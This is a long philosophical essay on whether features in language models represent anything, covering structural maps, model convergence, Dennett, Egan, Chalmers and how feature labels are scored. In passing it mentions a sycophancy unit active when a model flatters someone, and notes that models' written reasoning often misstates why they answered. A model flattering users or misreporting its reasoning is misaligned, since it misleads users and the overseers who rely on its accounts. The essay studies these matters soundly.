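The geometric version of the view starts from a structural correspondence, which pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. Suppose a model has a feature for each of three imaginary towns, and we plot them in two dimensions, with Ashby at (0, 0), Brill at (3, 0) and Corby at (3, 4). The distances between the points are

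Ashby–Brill: 3

Brill–Corby: 4

Ashby–Corby: √(3² + 4²) = 5.

If the towns are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart, the points match the ground at ten kilometres to the unit.

Such a map can be wrong by a definite amount. If the model placed Corby at (3, 3), the map would put it 30 kilometres from Brill instead of 40. But this is an error only if the map is supposed to show these towns. The same map would be accurate for three other towns that are 30, 30 and about 42 kilometres apart.

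*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) discusses several correspondences of this kind that researchers have found in models trained only on text. Abdou and colleagues gave BERT and two similar models prompts with colour words, and found that words for similar colours produced similar activations. The match with a standard three-dimensional chart of perceived colour was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations.

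### Why bare structure fits almost anything

Williams traces the main objection back at least to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Max Newman about Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Newman argued that if all we know about some things is that a relation of a certain structure holds among them, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

Turning the map by 90 degrees moves the points to (0, 0), (0, 3) and (−4, 3), but the distances between them are still 3, 4 and 5, so the distances don't determine which way is north. This is fairly harmless, since a street map turned on a table still shows the same streets.

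Relabelling is a more serious problem for this view. If we pair the point at (0, 0) with Brill, the one at (3, 0) with Corby and the one at (3, 4) with Ashby, the model's distances are 3 for Brill–Corby, 4 for Corby–Ashby and 5 for Ashby–Brill. These don't match the distances in kilometres, but they would match the bus times if those journeys took 30, 40 and 50 minutes. Even if there are no buses, we can make up a relation by listing the pairs and writing 3, 4 and 5 beside them. We can do the same for three coins, so if any relation counts, the three points correspond to every collection of three things.

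One could rule out made-up lists and allow only relations that exist independently of the list, such as distance. This would exclude the popes but not the buses or the relations among words. If people often mention nearby towns together, a model's map of the towns may match patterns in text as well as the towns' actual locations. Williams raises this possibility for colour. The model may rely only on how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy", and the match with perceived colour may be a side effect, since that usage reflects how the colours look.

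### Structure that the model exploits

Defenders of structural accounts reply that a correspondence gives a system content only if the system uses it. The standard example is the rat's brain, where certain cells are each active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections between cells to find a short path before the rat moves. The match between the connections and the layout of the surroundings would then explain why the rat reaches its destination.

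The first of Williams's two requirements for exploitation is that later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states. The shades of a person's neurons might happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the shades, so such a match would not meet the requirement. In language models, the relations sometimes do affect processing. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied a model that answered questions about capital cities and extracted the list of numbers it added to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same numbers when the model was about to answer "China" tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the model can't rely on this one step for every country.

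The match with the external things must also help explain why the system succeeds. Distances among activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances among its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Whether a language model's answer is a success depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it, so most texts still name Warsaw as the capital. Answering "Warsaw" is then a success for a model whose task is to predict text, but a failure for one whose task is to answer questions correctly. Williams follows Shea in determining a model's task by what its training reinforced.

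A model trained only to predict text might still use a map of the real world to make its predictions. To find out, Williams proposes changing the model's internal geometry in two ways, once to fit the facts better and once to fit the patterns in text better, then comparing how each change affects the model's success. This requires cases where the facts and the patterns differ, as they might for Australia if writers mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Chen and colleagues have done part of the experiment. When they pushed two models' activations for a city away from its true coordinates, the models got worse at naming its country. Pushing towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. However, they didn't test a geometry that fits the patterns in text better, and they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although they hadn't trained either model for that.

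The reply defeats Newman's objection, but the view loses most of its independence. If training history determines which correspondence counts, the duplicate chatbot's map is again about nothing. Structure still helps explain how a function could pass from the whole model to a feature that training rarely tested, which was difficult for teleosemantics alone. If feedback about hundreds of cities gives a map the function of matching their locations, a town that no rater asked about could get its content from its position on the map. This helps with the bridge feature only if the model uses the feature's relations to other landmarks in this way, which the feature's activity and effects on the output don't show.

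Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that in some special domains structure may be enough for meaning, though perhaps not for reference. Numbers are a plausible case, since being seven may consist of little more than coming after six.

### Whether different models converge on one structure

Newman's objection is about what a single structure can fit. If models trained very differently ended up with the same structure, that would still need an explanation, and the world they share is an obvious candidate. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, conjecture that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as images and texts would be different shadows of one world.

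Huh and colleagues compared models by the relations among their activations, because a given position in one model's list of activations has no counterpart in another's. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours within each model. An item's score is the fraction of those neighbours that the two models share, so three shared neighbours give a score of 0.3. The average over all items measures how similar the models are. Language models that predicted text better tended to score higher with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks were also more similar to each other.

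The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16 out of 1, meaning the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on the 1,024 pairs in the test. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

They also give a mathematical argument for convergence in an idealised world. Certain learning methods make two items similar to the degree that they occur together more often than chance, as measured by

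log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, their pointwise mutual information is log₂(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)) ≈ 2.32. Huh and colleagues assume that every event has exactly one image and one description. The probabilities are then the same for events, images and descriptions, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

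The assumption that ensures the models agree also makes their content indeterminate. If the similarities are identical for events, images and descriptions, they fit all three equally well, so they can't show that either model represents the events. Newman's relabelled map has the same problem, except that here nobody invented the relations.

### How much of the convergence survived correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can appear more similar merely because they are larger. Measures that compare the overall geometry of two models' activations give positive scores even when the activations are unrelated, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions in the activations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper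 models more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, then recomputed the best match many times. This gave a threshold that unrelated data would rarely exceed. They subtracted the threshold from the original score and rescaled the result so that perfect similarity remained 1. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are

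(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

(0.52 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.20,

so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before correction, the similarity scores rose with the language models' capability. After correction, the correlation with capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard measure of overall geometry and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

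Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) expanded the collection in which models could find neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million. The score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The lower score is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. With more items to choose from, a vision model might match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to another car of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, agreement stayed stable at every collection size. The original test counted ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it mostly measured agreement about broad categories. Newer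 language models also did not continue the upward trend when ranked by reasoning benchmarks.

The correction to overall geometry is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best, so it can rise faster than the score. In one family of language models, which had only three sizes, the correction changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, similarity still rose with size in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry "remains open".

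The best-supported finding is therefore that vision and language models agree on broad categories. This agreement gives little support to the geometric view of content, because the less detailed a shared structure is, the more domains it fits. Similarly, a list of each town's nearest neighbor would fit many more regions than a list of the distances between towns.

### What agreement between models leaves undecided

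Even full convergence wouldn't establish what the models' states represent, as Landau and Keren argued in July 2026. They accept that similar geometry shows that two models organise information in similar ways. But they note that Huh and colleagues sometimes also connect convergence with the view that successful scientific theories increasingly reveal the structure of reality. That connection requires an account of what the states represent, which comparing geometries doesn't provide.

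Landau and Keren's main argument uses the disjunction problem, which a second model doesn't help to solve. Two models that both group dimly lit horses with dogs will agree perfectly, whether their states mean "dog" and are sometimes wrong or mean "dog or dimly lit horse" and are always right. Like Shea, Landau and Keren recommend studying what the states do for the model and how later parts of it use them.

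Convergence is still some evidence, because a structure that appears in many models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run and is therefore a better candidate for something that training selects. But models can have similar structures without having learned them from the world directly, since people write the captions and choose what to photograph and describe. Koepke and colleagues say that models trained on overlapping internet data should be expected to agree on broad categories.

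### Measuring how ambiguous a structure is

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (December 2025), Lässig proposes a measure of how far relations fix content, and defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I | R), the uncertainty about its interpretation I that remains for someone who knows R. In the example of the three towns, an observer who has the unlabelled points and knows the distances on the ground can match the 3–4–5 triangle to the towns in only one way, so the ambiguity is zero. If the towns and the points both formed equilateral triangles, all six ways of labelling the points would fit, and the ambiguity would be log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

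Lässig tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits, each with ten output units, one per digit. Lässig shuffled the units and computed how similar each unit's incoming connections were to every other unit's. Lässig then tried all 3,628,800 possible orderings and chose the one whose similarities best matched the average of five other networks, whose units had known labels. For networks trained with dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, this identified every digit. For networks with standard training it identified 38%, compared with 10% by chance. With only two units the method did no better than guessing, because the similarity between two units is the same in either order.

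These results show that relations can be irregular enough to rule out every labelling but one, but not that the relations supply the labels. If someone replaced the digit labels in the five reference networks with the names of ten fruits, the procedure would assign those names just as reliably. Lässig acknowledges measuring ambiguity in a given context, which includes the type of network and the property to be identified. Lässig hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer this context from structure too. In a first test, a decoder could tell from the connections whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks. But it learned this from examples labelled by a person, so it too depended on an outside interpretation.

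The test is also easier with the output units than with a language model's features. The developers decided in advance which unit would stand for which digit and trained the network to match, so researchers could check every answer. Nobody has a list of correct labels for a language model's features.

The comparison between training methods gives another reason to doubt that the measure concerns meaning. Networks with and without dropout classified digits almost equally well. In both, the unit for "3" has the same function, which is to respond most strongly when the picture shows a 3. If ambiguity measured how definite a unit's content is, this unit would have much less definite content in the standard network, even though it works about as well there. The measure more plausibly detects how consistently training produces the same distinctive pattern of relations.

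## The view that a feature has content when the description works

Teleosemantics relies on a model's training history to determine what its features are about, and the structural view turned out to rely on it too. A fourth view doesn't require that history. It holds that if describing a system as having beliefs about bridges predicts its behavior better and more briefly than rival descriptions do, then the description is true, and there is no deeper fact about content to find. If so, the successes of interpretability could settle whether features mean anything.

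### Patterns that shorten a description

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended this view for human beliefs. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use to make good predictions even though nobody finds one by cutting an object open. He borrowed a test from data compression to decide when such things are real.

Dennett printed grids of 900 dots in stripes, ten black dots followed by ten white, and let random noise spoil some of them. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a tenth of the dots depart from the stripes, a sender can describe the stripes in a few words and then encode the exceptions, which takes about

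900 × 0.469 ≈ 422 bits,

where 0.469 is the uncertainty that remains when the odds are nine to one. If half the dots depart from the stripes, the exceptions take 900 bits by themselves, and mentioning the stripes saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

Dennett extends the test to beliefs with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A single rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid exactly. Small groups of cells drift across the grid and collide, and about ten trillion cells could in principle form a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows what the machine is can work out White's best move in her head and predict the next configuration from that.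 There is a small risk that she will be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting sensibly on them.

He also thinks such descriptions identify causes. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a crowd more reliably in New York than in Tokyo, and what the sign means to passers-by predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does.

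### Applying the test to one feature

Dennett wrote about whole agents, so applying his test to a single feature takes an extra step. Suppose a feature fires on passages about dogs and on some about wolves, and the label "dog" leads to the wrong prediction for 20 passages in 1,000. Identifying each exception takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), so listing all 20 takes about 200 bits. If "dog or wolf" takes 15 more bits to state but leaves only 4 exceptions, the total is about 15 + 40 = 55 bits, so it is the better description. If only one of the 20 exceptions were due to a wolf, the longer label would save 10 bits but add 15, so "dog" would be better despite its errors.

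This view gives an answer to the disjunction problem that doesn't depend on training. The duplicate chatbot's features would have the same content as the original's because the same descriptions work for both.

But with ten times as many passages, there would be about ten wolf exceptions. Encoding them would take over 100 bits, while the longer label would still add only 15. So given enough data, any error that a feature makes regularly becomes part of its content, and only random errors still count as errors. This is a problem because people make regular errors, such as seeing faces in electrical outlets, and a theory of content should allow for them.

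A defender of this view can reply that the description has to cover what the feature does as well as what activates it. Suppose a feature fires on a passage about a wolf, and the model then writes "leash" and "good boy". The description "the model mistook the wolf for a dog" explains both the firing and the continuation, while "dog or wolf" explains only the firing.

The fast pulse raises a similar difficulty, because it correlates with excitement but isn't about it. Mentioning excitement would shorten a record of someone's pulse, so compression alone can't be enough for content. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would exclude a thermostat, since one simple mechanical description covers everything it does. The Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this condition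 better, because it responds to both a photograph of the bridge and its name in Korean, which share very little apart from the bridge.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Dennett's intentional stance belongs to a tradition that includes Davidson's "radical interpretation" of 1973. David Lewis gave the problem its standard form a year later, in a passage that Chalmers (2025) quotes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We begin with only the physical facts about a man called Karl, and we must use them to "solve for the rest", which is what he believes, desires and means by his words.

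The unknown beliefs and desires constrain one another. If Karl takes an umbrella, he may want to stay dry and believe that it will rain, or he may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas leak. Both interpretations make sense of the action, but the second fits poorly if he also closes the windows and brings in the washing. The interpreter looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the most sense of everything he does.

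Davidson let the interpreter use only Karl's behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including those about Karl's brain. Interpretability is closer to Lewis's version. Chalmers observes that Lewis didn't consider his task practical, since nobody knows enough about a person's brain, but that researchers can know a model's computations almost completely.

More than one interpretation may fit all the evidence. Davidson found this harmless, like giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thinks the interpretations can really disagree. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a compact account of Ella's beliefs, and each treats his own failures as noise. Their predictions differ, sometimes on grave matters, but both do well over the years, and neither can improve his account by studying the other's successes. Dennett concludes that both accounts describe real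 patterns and that no further fact makes one of them the correct account.

In a footnote, Dennett gives a case that is more troubling for interpretability. Two people agree exactly on what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which program it is really running has no answer. If the same is true of features, there may sometimes be no answer to whether a firing is a mistake, even for someone who can predict every firing.

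Williams and colleagues recommend a similar tolerance about how to divide a network into features. The number and fineness of the units that a sparse autoencoder produces depend on the researchers' choices. Williams and colleagues would judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. They doubt that there has to be one true division, though many researchers treat the variation as a sign that it hasn't been found yet.

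### Egan's intentional gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, also connects content with the usefulness of a description, but she draws a more deflationary conclusion. Her main example is the psychologist David Marr's account of early vision, in which one mechanism computes how quickly light intensity changes from point to point across the retina. This mathematical description would still be true if the same mechanism were part of the ear. Egan uses "mathematical content" for the numbers that the mechanism's states stand for under this description.

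Vision scientists go further and say that certain states represent edges, the boundaries of objects. Egan calls this cognitive content and says it belongs to an "intentional gloss", an informal account that connects the mathematics to the scientists' original question of how animals see their surroundings. In dim light, a shadow may produce the state that an edge normally produces. The mechanism still performs its usual computation, but scientists call the result a mistake because it doesn't help the animal see what is there.

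Egan illustrates how much the gloss depends on its audience by imagining a planet where light behaves differently and the same mechanism tracks shadows instead of edges. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the writer says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The new edition is accurate but sells badly on Earth, because readers need an appendix to relate edgedows to what they want to know.

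Actual disputes can end in the same way, with neither side needing to refute the other. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan suggests that a scientist studying the frog's place in its environment may say that its brain state represents flies, while one studying how its eyes work may say it represents small dark moving things.

Dennett and Egan both let an observer's interests influence which content to ascribe, but they disagree about whether the content is really there. For Dennett, the pattern exists before anyone notices it, and someone who predicts the chess machine cell by cell has missed something. For Egan, the internal states are real, and so are their correlations with the world. These states and correlations, together with the mathematics, explain the system's successes and failures without any appeal to content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content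 pragmatism*, say that Egan's gloss helps with our projects but "does not describe anything real". But Egan doesn't regard content as a mere fiction, and Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism.

The disagreement depends on whether a description that attributes no content could support as many predictions in as few words. For a single feature, it probably could. "This unit fires on texts about the bridge and makes the model write about the bridge" supports the same predictions as "this unit represents the bridge", so Egan's position seems more natural. But no manageable list of correlations supports nearly as many predictions about the chess machine as "it is trying to checkmate Black", so Dennett has the better case there.

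A commenter on Egan's Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* objected that Egan can't separate the theory from the gloss, because a scientist must already see the frog's mechanism as one for catching prey to decide which correlations matter. Egan answered that scientists do describe what they want to explain in terms of content, but that their explanation needn't use those terms. A researcher who looks for a "deception" feature because she wants to explain deception can give the same answer. She can explain the model's behaviour by the feature's causes and effects, and use "deception" only to say which behaviour she has explained.

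### From concepts to whole propositions

Only a whole claim, such as "this text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", can be true or false. Anyone who calls a feature's firing a mistake is therefore treating the firing as a claim, although a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" names only a concept.

Chalmers argues that interpretability should look directly for propositions and the system's attitude to each one. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The attitude matters as well as the proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one. He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Ideally, it would produce a "thought log", a running list of a model's most important attitudes. An entry for a chess program might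 record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

Chalmers avoids debates about whether models have minds by using "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees in this sense. That makes his project easier to begin, but it also means a successful thought log wouldn't show that a model believes anything in the way people do.

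In January 2025, he found that no existing method could produce such a log. Causal tracing, a form of patching that looks for where a model stores a given fact, tests one chosen fact at a time, and its results are sensitive to wording. A probe for a proposition needs examples in which someone knows whether the proposition is true, which are easy to get for an Othello board but hard to get for most of the world. Separate probes also can't list propositions that nobody thought to look for. Feng and colleagues partly solved this by training one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name goes with which country. They could then assemble propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of a few kinds chosen in advance.

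Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody thought to look for, but they mostly find concepts. They can't have a unit for every proposition. An autoencoder would need 40 million units to have one for each pairing of 200,000 people with 200 countries they might live in, which is more than the largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has. Some units may not even be concepts. A "sycophancy" unit that is active when a model flatters someone may reflect a habit of flattering, which a model could have without any concept of flattery.

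The reasoning that models write out before they answer is already in sentences and may mention goals and probabilities. But Chalmers notes that this reasoning often misstates why a model gave its answer and probably leaves out much of what influenced it. With the other methods, researchers still largely can't identify goals and probabilities.

These shortcomings matter to the view that content depends on successful description. In radical interpretation, the interpreter works out beliefs and desires together, because neither predicts an action without the other. We can't predict what the model will do from a list of active concepts alone, so such a list falls short of the kind of description Dennett or Lewis had in mind.

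### Three tiers of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a model connects the many appearances of one thing. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco, and may keep track of facts as they change. In principled understanding, it finds a rule that connects many facts.

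A feature contributes to the lowest tier by bringing different descriptions and pictures of a thing under one internal state. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to what a concept does for a person. They concede to sceptics that correlation isn't enough, since any system that compresses its data well will contain states that correlate with whatever produced the data. They also require the state to help cause the model's successful behaviour. To explain the difference between correct and incorrect uses, they mention assessment by other people and functions acquired in training, so their account of this tier also draws on the rival views.

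The highest tier gives the clearest example of a description that works. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model to add numbers on a loop of 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits to state, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. The description "it adds on a loop of 113" takes only a few words. Early in training, this description failed because the model had memorised its examples and did badly on sums it hadn't seen. Later the model got nearly all of those sums right. Nanda and colleagues found that it did this by turning numbers into rotations around a circle and combining the rotations.

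The mechanisms in larger models are less tidy. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. They describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which embody understanding while others are shallow shortcuts, and warn that we can't tell from good answers which kind produced them.

Dennett could accept this more easily than his opponent Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. For Dennett, "it adds" can be true of a model even if no single part of it adds. But Beckmann and Queloz's warning still applies to his view, because a mix of shortcuts may match a description on familiar cases but not on new ones.

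### Whether some description always fits

The most common objection to this view is that interpretations are too easy to find. On the account of computation Egan uses, a physical system adds if we can pair its states with numbers so that the states for two numbers cause the state for their sum. Egan says that "mappings are cheap". If any pairing counts, almost everything has content, including the wall that Searle said was running a word processor.

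The second hand of a kitchen clock passes through 60 positions a minute. If we pair each position with one of the first 60 moves of a chess game, we can describe the clock as playing chess, and the description fits everything the clock does in that minute. But with about 30 legal moves at each turn, specifying one move takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, so the list of pairings takes about 294 bits. Writing down the game without the clock takes just as many, so the interpretation saves no bits.

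Dennett makes the same point about a scheme that gives each of his grids a name and transmits only the name. Naming every possible grid requires names up to 900 bits long, even though a single name like "F" is much shorter. Similarly, when an interpretation lists its cases separately, the list contains the complexity.

The clock also fails on new cases. If someone plays a different move against it, the list has no reply, and the hand moves on as before. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" did hold on new cases, because a feature that researchers had derived from text also responded to photographs of the bridge. Dennett makes a similar comparison with astrology, whose followers see elaborate patterns in events. He writes that people have become rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

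Requiring a description to be simple and predictive therefore rules out the clock and the wall, but not rivals that are equally simple. The notes from the household with a dog called Rex can be read as about a dog that barks or a cat that purrs. The two readings are equally short and predict the same notes.

To choose between them, we have to include the pets in what the description should predict. Egan imposes this kind of requirement. She writes that one could interpret a system's states as share prices only if they followed the market, which would require a causal connection to it. This settles the case of Rex, since the notes from that household vary with what the dog does. But it also makes the content of a model's features depend on facts outside the model, which we can't learn by inspecting its activations. If several descriptions still do equally well once we include those facts,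 Dennett would accept the tie. Someone who thinks that every meaningful state has one definite content would have to reject his view.

### What Bruner would say

Bruner objected to computability as the test of a good theory and blamed it for driving meaning out of psychology. He would probably object to this view too, because it comes close to making computability the test of meaning itself. Dennett takes his measure of pattern from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if the shortest program that specifies it is about as long as the series.

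Bruner would like other parts of the view. Davidson and Lewis start from interpretation, as he wanted psychologists to do, and his own account of the Goodhertz family does fairly well by Dennett's test. The contrast between home and "the real world" brings together many separate stories from six people, and it might help predict how one of them would describe a new job. But Bruner would deny that prediction or compression is what makes the contrast important. He wanted to know how the family understood their lives, and an interpretation could show him that even if it didn't improve anyone's predictions.

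The philosopher R. A. Sharpe made a related objection to Dennett, citing Proust's novels, where prediction is hardly the point. Dennett agreed that people interest us most when they surprise us, but answered that surprises stand out only against a background of routine prediction, on which all interpretation depends. Bruner could accept that interpreters need this background and still deny that it explains what meaning is.

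It is hard to decide whether his objection begs the question. If he says that a description could predict everything a system does and still leave out what its states mean, he assumes that meaning is more than what makes such descriptions work, which Dennett denies. But Dennett also assumes that a description works when it predicts and compresses. A reader who thinks that a description of a life should also make it intelligible to the person living it has no reason to accept this, however well the description predicts.

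## Whether a label that fits a feature's activity says what the feature is about

If a feature has whatever content its best description gives it, researchers already measure content when they write short descriptions of features and score each one by how well it predicts when the feature fires. On the other three views, a description could predict every firing and still be wrong about what the feature represents.

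### How researchers make and score a label

To label a feature, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and keep the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. A person or another language model reads these passages and proposes a description, such as "references to dogs". The researchers then give the description to a judge, usually a language model, which uses it to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. The judge's accuracy is the label's score. In a harder version, the judge estimates how strongly the feature fires at every token, and researchers compare the estimates with the real activations.

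Much of this work concerns neurons, the single units in a layer that each output one number. Early labels for them fitted badly. Nick Cammarata writes in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a 2023 Anthropic study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

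In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did much better with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then substituted activity that a judge had simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The researchers also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

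Random text makes the first of these tests fairly easy to pass. Suppose a test contains 100 passages on which a feature fires, 90 about dogs and 10 about wolves, and 100 random passages, one of which is about a cat. A judge with the label "dog" gets 90 + 100 = 190 of the 200 right, or 95%. A judge with the label "animal" gets 100 + 99 = 199 right, or 99.5%, although the feature doesn't fire on cats. Passages about cats and horses would show that "animal" is too broad, but someone has to think to include them.

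Scores also depend on which firings count. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so a label for the strong firings covers most of what matters in that model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in error in 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons on each token, and the smallest needed 37.9%. A label that describes only the strongest few per cent of firings would leave out more of what those models use. Ignoring the weaker firings may also change what a neuron appears to be about. One of Cammarata's neurons fires strongly on the Titanic, and weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period.

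### The label that abolishes error

In the 1980s, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem against theories like Dretske's, which start from the information a state carries. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages, 900 about dogs and 100 about wolves. The 100 wolf firings are errors if the feature means "dog", but not if it means "dog or wolf". Anyone who picks the label that best fits the firings will pick "dog or wolf", and will pick a similarly broad label for every other feature, because a label can always be extended to cover the firings that don't fit.

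The choice changes if the score also counts the passages on which the feature does not fire. Say the collection has 1,000 passages about each animal. "Dog" is then wrong about the 100 dog passages the feature missed and the 100 wolf passages it fired on, 200 in all. "Dog or wolf" is wrong about the 100 missed dog passages and 900 missed wolf passages, so "dog" scores much better. But suppose the 100 wolves that set off the feature are the only tame ones. "Dog or tame wolf" is then wrong only about the 100 missed dog passages. If those are also the only passages that call a dog a hound, "dog not called a hound, or tame wolf" makes no errors. Dennett's preference for short descriptions would rule out such labels, but only until there was enough data for their better fit to outweigh their length.

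Scoring counts each mismatch between a label and a feature's activity as an error in the label. But a mismatch would also occur if the label were correct and the feature misrepresented a wolf as a dog. The judge's accuracy would be the same in both cases.

Fodor's solution was that wolves set off a "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, wolves would stop too, but dogs could still set it off if wolves stopped. This is hard to test in a person, but researchers could retrain a language model until dogs no longer activated the feature, then check whether wolves still did. However, there are many ways to break the response to dogs. Some would also break the response to wolves, whatever the feature is about, so a defender of Fodor's theory would need a reason to prefer one way over another.

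The problem arises when researchers count a neuron's meanings. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has to do with tornadoes. They sort such firings into "modes" according to which other neurons cause them and which ones use the result, and they report that most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. But they note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several "can depend on choices about what constitutes a single concept". Cammarata estimates that in another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one views as "one thing". If a neuron fires for both dogs and wolves, a researcher who thinks of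 them as canines will report one job, while another will report two, or one job and some errors.

### What the same methods find when there is less to find

One way to test a labelling method is to apply it where it should fail, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes in 2019. In their main example, probes had to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe and a more flexible one both identified parts of speech about 97% of the time. On the random labels, the linear probe was right about 71% of the time and the flexible one about 93%. The flexible probe therefore did only about 4 points better on parts of speech than on random labels, compared with 26 for the linear probe,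 so much of its success could have come from its capacity to memorise.

Zhang and McCoy avoid this worry by calculating probes from their formula for binding words to grammatical roles, instead of training them. The calculated probes did about as well as trained ones, which is good evidence that the activations contain the information in the form the formula describes. This result has no bearing on whether the activations could be wrong.

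The most awkward control for feature labels is a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, labelled the resulting units automatically, and found that the labels scored similarly to those for trained models. Even a random network turns each word into its own list of numbers, and random arithmetic mostly keeps those lists distinct, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word "dog" and a judge can use the label to predict when it is active. The label fits because the text has structure and the network preserves some of it.

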